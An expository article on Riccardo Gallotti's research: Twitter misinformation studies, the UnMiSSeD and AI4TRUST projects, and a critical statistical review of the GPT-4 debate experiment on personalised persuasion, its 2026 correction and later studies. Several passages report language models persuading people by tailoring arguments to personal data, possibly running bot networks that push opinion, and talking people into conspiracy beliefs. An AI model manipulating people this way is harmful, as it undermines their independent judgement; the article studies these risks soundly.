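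The study used 2.5 million original tweets from the Observatory's 2020 data, each with a classifiable link. The tweets came from 25 countries, including Italy, Germany and Brazil but not the United States or Britain. The full sample had 211,493 users, but entropy is unreliable for short sequences, so the final comparison used only about 18,000 of them.

The simplest measure of variety is log₂ N, where N is the number of different sites a person shares. It is 2 bits for four sites and 3 bits for eight. A stricter measure also accounts for the order in which the person shares them. Someone who alternates between two sites has a lower entropy by this measure than someone who picks between them at random, because their next share is easier to predict. The lower the ratio of the second measure to the first, the more regular the person's habits are.

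In this sample, users who had shared at least one link to a hoax or conspiracy site drew on a wider range of sites than other users, and the range grew with the number of such links they shared. They were also more regular in their choices. Links to hoax and conspiracy sites tended to follow each other more often than expected from their number alone, a pattern that Bertani and colleagues call "misinformation hot streaks".

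Part of the variety may reflect how much these people post. Anyone who has shared more than 100 high-risk links is very active, and active users have more chances to share many different sites. Bertani and colleagues report that the differences disappeared when they shuffled the categories at random, which counts against this explanation. Comparing users with equal numbers of posts would be more convincing.

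In *Early morning hour and evening usage habits increase misinformation-spread*, Stockinger, Gallotti and Hausladen (2024) sorted frequent Italian users into three groups by when they usually posted, with peaks at 9:30 am, around noon and 11:15 pm. They put people with fewer than 240 posts in a fourth group. Potentially disinformative sites made up 27% to 37% of the evening group's rated content, depending on the hour, consistently more than in any other group.

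The title implies that late hours cause the problem, and tiredness would be a natural reason. The researchers tested this roughly by treating each group's busiest 16-hour stretch as its waking day. Outside those hours, all three groups of frequent users shared less content that was potentially disinformative, and only the infrequent posters shared more. Evening users may therefore differ from others in some other way, such as age, work or politics.

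### Science in 400 million tweets

The largest study of the Observatory's data came out of UnMiSSeD, short for "Understanding Misinformation and Science in Societal Debates". The project ran in 2024–2025, with Fondazione Bruno Kessler (FBK) and the University of Geneva as partners, according to Leiden University's *UnMiSSeD* page. The European Media and Information Fund gave it a grant of €398,913, according to FBK.

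In *Mapping the interaction between science and misinformation in COVID-19 tweets* (2025), Alvarez-Zuzek, Bascur and colleagues analysed 407.9 million tweets posted by 27.5 million users from January 2020 to March 2023. They used the Altmetric database to find tweets that mentioned a scientific publication. They challenged the "deficit model", the idea that people believe and spread falsehoods because too little science reaches them.

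Of the roughly 1.2 million users who had shared a scientific publication, 44.9% had also shared an unreliable source, compared with 13.8% of all users. This is fairly good evidence against the deficit model, at least for people who post links, but the two habits are less closely related than these percentages suggest. A single tweet was enough to put someone in either group, so heavy users easily ended up in both. The correlation between the proportion of a user's tweets that shared scientific publications and the proportion that shared unreliable sources was only 0.20.

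FBK's *What a 400-Million-Tweet study revealed about the “War on Science”* (2025) gives slightly different percentages and draws a doubtful conclusion from them. It calls users who share unreliable sources "far more insular" because a much smaller percentage of them also share science (14.6% in the preprint) than the other way round. But both percentages describe the same group of about half a million people, who make up a smaller share of the users sharing unreliable sources because there are more of those users. Users who shared reliable news were even less likely to share science (11.7%).

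The researchers then took the 7,905 publications that at least 100 people had shared and split them in half by the proportion of those people who also shared unreliable sources. Preprints, which scientists post before peer review, made up 17.2% of the half with higher proportions and 10.1% of the other half. Publications in the first half averaged 108 citations, compared with 370 in the second. Retractions were twice as common in the first half, at 0.2% against 0.1%, but that is only about eight papers against four. The dividing line was high, at 76%, so even for a "reliably used" paper, about three quarters of the people who shared it could also have shared unreliable sources.

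These papers were not necessarily wrong. The one most widely shared by users of unreliable sources was an article in the medical journal *BMJ* about data integrity in Pfizer's vaccine trial. Of the people who shared it, 90% had also shared unreliable sources, but 94% of those had also shared reliable ones. Alvarez-Zuzek and colleagues suggest that the problem is often how people interpret a result.

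They also found that scientific content was more prominent in countries where scientists tweeted more. In Panama, just 16 scientists posted 535 links to scientific sources. Gallotti told FBK that "even small numbers of engaged scientists can reshape a country's information landscape". The study can't support this causal claim. The scientists' own tweets count towards the scientific total, so some correlation was bound to appear, and scientists may also be more active where the public is already interested.

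Although these studies share a database, their percentages are not comparable, because each draws the line around bad sources differently:

| Study | Types of site on the wrong side of the line |
|---|---|
| Gallotti and colleagues, 2020 | Satire, clickbait, political, hoax, conspiracy |
| Bertani and colleagues, 2024 | Hoax, conspiracy |
| Stockinger and colleagues, 2024 | Political, hoax, conspiracy |
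| Alvarez-Zuzek and colleagues, 2025 | As in 2020, but only hoax and conspiracy in the comparison of countries |

Partisan political sites make the biggest difference. Many people would hesitate to put a strongly left-wing or right-wing news site in the same category as one that makes up medical cures.

### AI4TRUST

Since January 2023, Gallotti has coordinated AI4TRUST, a European Union research project against online disinformation that was planned to end in March 2026. The project addresses some of the gaps in the Observatory's method. In 2020, Gallotti and colleagues had to discard links to YouTube because a list of websites can't be used to rate individual videos, and they named better multilingual data as a goal for future work. In March 2023, FBK promised that AI4TRUST would automatically analyse text, audio and video in seven languages.

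AI4TRUST aims to improve fact-checking while keeping people in the process. Software can search far more material than any newsroom, while fact-checkers can call witnesses or find original documents. By November 2025 the project had produced a platform that combines AI with a network of journalists and fact-checkers, according to FBK's *Those who speak poorly, think poorly and live poorly* (2025). A fair test of the platform would compare how quickly and accurately fact-checkers work with and without it.

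Gallotti was interested in combining people and machines before AI4TRUST began, and gave a talk at an Italian AI conference in 2022 on "social norms to counteract misinformation" in hybrid systems of humans and AI. Social norms are the unwritten rules that people expect each other to follow so, judging by the title, the talk was about changing how users behave, rather than only detecting and removing what they post.

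Generative AI complicated the role of machines in misinformation, because the same language model that helps a fact-checker could also write false stories at almost no cost. In 2024, AI4TRUST and three other European projects published a white paper on the "advances, challenges and opportunities" that generative AI brings to disinformation. Gallotti has also suggested using language models to write counter-narratives to misinformation.

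The project also reached out to policymakers. In December 2025, FBK went to Brussels to support the European Democracy Shield, an EU initiative to protect democratic debate from manipulation. In February 2026, AI4TRUST held two events there for researchers, the media and public officials.

### Platforms, proportion and abundant words

Gallotti interviewed the journalist Luca De Biase in public in Trento on 19 November 2025, and some of the questions included Gallotti's own views on media policy. In one, Gallotti said that social media interfaces encourage people to collect followers and judge every message, and that this has turned everyone into an "expert" with an opinion, though not necessarily an informed one. De Biase replied that platforms act as editors and should be held responsible for what they carry.

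The Twitter studies observe a single platform, so they offer little evidence of what a different design would do. A 2020 article by Gallotti, De Domenico and others provides more evidence because it compares moderated and unmoderated platforms. Gallotti also raised the question of researchers' access to platform data under the EU's Digital Services Act. The Observatory had depended on the data Twitter chose to release and was subject to its 1% limit.

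On climate change, Gallotti said that 89% of people want stronger action but do not realise that they are the majority. Gallotti partly blames false balance, the practice of giving scientifically wrong positions as much room as the evidence. The UnMiSSeD article, which Gallotti co-wrote, cautions, however, that talk of a "war on science" can shut down legitimate discussion, and gives the early dismissal of a possible laboratory origin for the coronavirus as an example. The two positions are compatible if editors give weak claims less space without banning them, though someone still has to decide which claims are weak.

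Gallotti asked whether words still matter now that "automatic word generators" have made them overabundant. In response, De Biase proposed treating anything a language model writes as one more document to verify.

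## The GPT-4 debate experiment and Gallotti's public statements

The Twitter studies recorded what people shared, so they could not show whether a post had changed anyone's mind. In the GPT-4 experiment, participants were randomly assigned an opponent and gave their opinion before and after the debate.

Gallotti supervised the study, and Salvi was affiliated with both EPFL and FBK when the article appeared in May 2025. The preprint, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), listed only EPFL as Salvi's institution. EPFL's ethics committee also approved the experiment, so most of the work probably took place in Lausanne.

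### How the debates worked

Between December 2023 and April 2024, the researchers recruited 900 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Participants first filled in a survey on their gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and politics. Every five minutes, software paired those who were ready with either another participant or GPT-4. It also drew a topic at random, such as "Should students have to wear school uniforms?", and told each participant which side to argue, regardless of their own views.

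In half of the debates, one debater could also see the other's survey answers. This tested personalisation, which means fitting arguments to what is known about the person addressed. GPT-4's instructions in these debates were to "astutely use this information" to persuade its opponent.

The 30 topics were divided into three groups of ten, based on how strongly a separate sample of 60 Americans felt about them. Keeping the penny in circulation was in the group with the weakest opinions, and considering race in college admissions was in the group with the strongest. The experiment had 12 conditions, which combined two kinds of opponent, with or without personal data, and the three topic groups. Each condition had 50 debates, for a total of 600.

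Every debate had the same four stages:

1. **Screening (1 minute):** participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5, before they knew which side they would argue.
2. **Opening (4 minutes):** both sides set out their main arguments.
3. **Rebuttal (3 minutes):** they responded to each other.
4. **Conclusion (3 minutes):** they answered the rebuttal or repeated their case.

Participants then rated their agreement again and guessed whether they had faced a human or an AI, before learning the answer.

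To measure persuasion, the researchers flipped the scores of everyone who had argued for a proposition by subtracting them from 6, so that a higher score always meant more agreement with the opponent. For instance, if someone argued for school uniforms and their score fell from 4 to 3, their flipped score rose from 2 to 3, one point towards the opponent.

### Results against human opponents

Salvi and Gallotti and their co-authors reported the results as odds. The odds of an outcome are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. Here the outcome is finishing the debate above a given score on the flipped scale, after allowing for the participant's starting score. Debates between two humans without personal data are the baseline:

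| Opponent | People analysed | Change in odds | 95% confidence interval | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 300 | Baseline | | |
| Human with personal data | 150 | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% | 0.38 |
| GPT-4 | 150 | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% | 0.30 |
| GPT-4 with personal data | 150 | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% | < 0.01 |

P is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real difference. Researchers usually call a result significant when P is below 0.05, so only GPT-4 with personal data differed significantly from the baseline.

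Suppose 40% of people who debate a human finish above a certain score. Their odds of doing so are 0.40/0.60 = 0.67. An 81.2% increase raises the odds to 1.21, or a probability of 55%.

News reports mostly used a different figure, 64.4%, which comes from the same result:

1.812 / (1 + 1.812) = 0.644

Suppose one person debated GPT-4, which had their personal data, and another debated a human. If one of them moved further towards their opponent than the other, the statistical model gives a 64.4% chance that it was the person who debated GPT-4. This excludes pairs who moved equally far. The confidence interval for the odds corresponds to a range of 56% to 72%. The study did not count wins, so 64.4% is not the share of debates that GPT-4 won.

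Salvi called this result "a landslide" in an interview with Eric Dolan for the news site PsyPost, but it looks smaller on the original scale. In a simpler analysis, the difference between personalised GPT-4 and the human baseline was 0.36 points on the five-point scale. Most of that gap came from the human debates, where people moved 0.22 points *away* from their opponents on average, according to the preprint. People who debated personalised GPT-4 moved only 0.14 points towards it. With 150 people and the spread of scores in the preprint, chance could fairly easily produce a shift that large.

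Salvi and colleagues suggested that participants had partly persuaded themselves, since participants wrote their own arguments before reading their opponent's. The experiment therefore shows that personalised GPT-4 did better than human opponents under these conditions, but it is much weaker evidence that GPT-4 persuaded people to agree with it.

The effect was no longer significant for the topics on which people felt most strongly (+64.2%, P = 0.14). The estimate is still large and rests on only a third of the data, so this result doesn't show that strong opinions protect people from persuasion. The preprint also reports that the topic groups corresponded very poorly to how strongly participants felt.

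### The correction of September 2026

The article originally also claimed that GPT-4 with personal data was significantly more persuasive than GPT-4 without it (P = 0.04). Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) withdrew this claim in *Author Correction* on 3 September 2026 because of a calculation error. The corrected difference is +48.7% (confidence interval −2.9% to +127.6%, P = 0.07). The error was already in the March 2024 preprint, so the claim had circulated for two and a half years.

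The experiment therefore no longer shows that personal data made GPT-4 more persuasive. The data may have helped, perhaps a lot, but the interval also includes no effect. The comparison with human opponents stands, and the figures of 81.2% and 64.4% are unchanged. However, that comparison changes both the opponent and the information, so it cannot separate their effects.

GPT-4 significantly outperformed the human baseline with personal data but not without it. This doesn't establish that the data made GPT-4 more persuasive, because one effect can fall just inside the significance threshold and another outside it without the two being reliably different. Establishing that requires a direct comparison of GPT-4 with and without the data, which gave a P of 0.07. Dolan (2025), in *Scientists demonstrate that “AI’s superhuman persuasiveness is already a reality”*, nevertheless treated the data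 as decisive and described GPT-4 as "uniquely good at using personal traits".

The corrected text still contains the claim that GPT-4 used personal information "more effectively than humans". Having this information multiplied the odds by 1.49 for GPT-4 and by 0.84 for humans, but the correction doesn't report the test this claim needs, which is a comparison of those two effects. A rough calculation from the published intervals gives a P of about 0.05 for the difference, so the evidence for the claim is borderline.

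It is also unclear how the personal data would have made GPT-4 more persuasive. GPT-4's writing style was almost the same with and without the data, and the researchers suspect that it chose different arguments instead. Salvi gave PsyPost the example of universal basic income, which GPT-4 presented to Republicans as a source of economic growth and to Democrats as a way to reduce inequality. The example shows that GPT-4 tailored its arguments, but it is not evidence that the tailoring persuaded anyone.

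Much larger experiments suggest that personalisation helps only slightly. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 language models on 76,977 people in the United Kingdom. Conversations without personalisation moved opinions by 8.5 points on a 100-point scale, and personalisation added 0.43 points. Telling the model to provide facts and evidence added 2.29 points over a basic instruction to be persuasive. An experiment with 150 people per group would almost certainly be too small to detect a 0.43-point effect.

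### Limits and later studies

Because the software assigned sides at random, many human debaters had to defend positions they did not hold, which may have made them less convincing. When the researchers compared personalised GPT-4 only with humans who agreed with their assigned side, it still did better (+122.8%), but the wide interval, from +6.2% to +367.3%, leaves the size of its advantage uncertain.

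The format was also artificial, since few online arguments have timed stages, anonymous opponents and payment for taking part. The time limits were probably hardest on humans who received personal data about their opponents. They had four minutes to read the data, think of a way to use it and type their argument. Salvi and Gallotti therefore call the study a proof of concept and suggest that future experiments include experts such as competitive debaters and political campaigners.

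*A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found no overall difference in persuasiveness between language models and humans. The standardised effect was 0.02 (P = 0.53), and an effect of 0.2 is normally considered small. Two of the 12 estimates came from the GPT-4 debates, which were the only ones with personalisation. The average is weak evidence about newer systems because five estimates came from GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and seven measured the effect of a single message instead of a conversation. The results also varied widely between studies.

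In June 2026, a study tested AI against the kind of experts missing from the GPT-4 debates. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, analysed 18,978 text conversations, most of them about British policy. The people to be persuaded did not have to argue an assigned side. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political, which gave the researchers a baseline that the GPT-4 experiment lacked. The models included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, both much newer than GPT-4. All figures are in points on a 100-point scale:

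| Human persuaders | Their effect on opinions | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen Prolific workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can provide. Elite debaters took 95 seconds to write a message of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers limited the AI to human message length and speed, it tied with elite debaters who had received extra coaching.

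GPT-4 had no such advantage in the earlier debates. Its instructions limited it to one or two sentences per stage, and it wrote less than the humans did. The two results are still compatible because GPT-4 debated ordinary people. The coached debaters who tied with the slowed-down AI moved opinions by 9.7 points, about twice as much as random Prolific workers did.

Hackenburg and colleagues also recontacted participants five to ten months after their conversations. By then, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of human persuaders from 7.3 to 0.4. The GPT-4 experiment measured opinions only once after the debate, so it does not show whether its effect lasted.

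### Gallotti's statements on AI persuasion

Gallotti told *MIT Technology Review* in May 2025 that it was now technically possible to build a network of automated accounts, run by language models, that pushes public opinion in one direction. Gallotti added that such a network could spread disinformation that would be very hard to debunk in real time.

The experiment supports one part of this warning, that a language model can argue at least as well as an ordinary person. It did not involve a network, false stories or people scrolling through a feed. To match the experiment's conditions, an automated account would first have to get someone to argue with it for ten minutes.

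Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the persuasion seen in studies has not carried over to the real world, and Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, also expects real-world influence to be harder to achieve. Hackenburg and colleagues report that political campaigns and covert influence operations use AI for two-way text conversations, though nobody has shown that this changes many minds. Influence spread thinly over many accounts would be difficult to detect, so Tadepalli's flat "no" goes too far, but Gallotti's warning is also difficult to test.

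In FBK's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) now more persuasive than humans in debates?*, published on 20 May 2025, Gallotti called on online platforms to strengthen their safeguards against AI-driven persuasion. The experiment did not test any safeguards, but it gives some reason to doubt two obvious ones. Labelling AI-written messages may not help much, since about three quarters of the people who debated GPT-4 recognised it as an AI anyway. Restricting access to personal data may achieve less than the original article implied, now that it is uncertain how much the data helps GPT-4 persuade people.

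In the same statement, Gallotti proposed using language models to personalise counter-narratives for people who come across misleading posts. Gallotti mentioned that FBK was pursuing this through AI4TRUST, then described early results on conspiracy beliefs as encouraging. The debate article attributes those results to a 2024 study by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, in which people discussed their beliefs with GPT-4. A reader of the statement could easily mistake them for AI4TRUST's own.

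That study is good evidence that a conversation with an AI can weaken a false belief, but reading a reply to someone else's post is a different situation. Costello and others reported in 2026 that language models can also talk people into conspiracy beliefs. In the June 2026 experiments, inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people could hardly tell them apart. Counter-narratives would therefore need checking before anyone posts them.

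Gallotti was more cautious about another result. Participants who thought they had debated an AI agreed more with their opponent than those who thought they had debated a human (37.4% higher odds, P = 0.03). Gallotti told *MIT Technology Review* that which caused which was an open question. People may concede more easily when they think their opponent is an AI, or they may decide their opponent was an AI after losing the argument.

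*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some were told that their partner was an AI and others that it was a human, but a language model wrote all the replies. Those who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Believing that an opponent is an AI can therefore make people easier to persuade, although in the GPT-4 debates, being persuaded may also have led participants to believe their opponent was an AI.

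The reason also differs from the one Gallotti and the other researchers suggested. Tomaino's participants saw little point in arguing with an AI because they thought it could not change its mind. This probably explains only a small part of GPT-4's advantage. When the researchers took participants' guesses into account, the effect of personalised GPT-4 was still +70.2%.

Gallotti returned to the subject at Wired Next Fest in Rovereto in autumn 2025. In its account of the event, Fondazione Bruno Kessler wrote that the AI had been more persuasive "to the audience" in 64.4% of cases, but the experiment had no audience, and the researchers measured the opinions of the debaters themselves. The foundation also wrote that participants changed their opinions more when they "knew" they were facing a machine, although they had only guessed after the debate whether they had been. Neither phrase is a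 direct quotation from Gallotti.

Gallotti said at the event that AI had made persuasion "easier, faster and more accessible". The GPT-4 experiment did not measure speed or cost, but the June 2026 study supports the point about speed. He advised the public, "If the machine cannot be critical, we have to be". Tomaino's experiments suggest this will take some effort, because people tend to argue less when they know they are talking to a machine.
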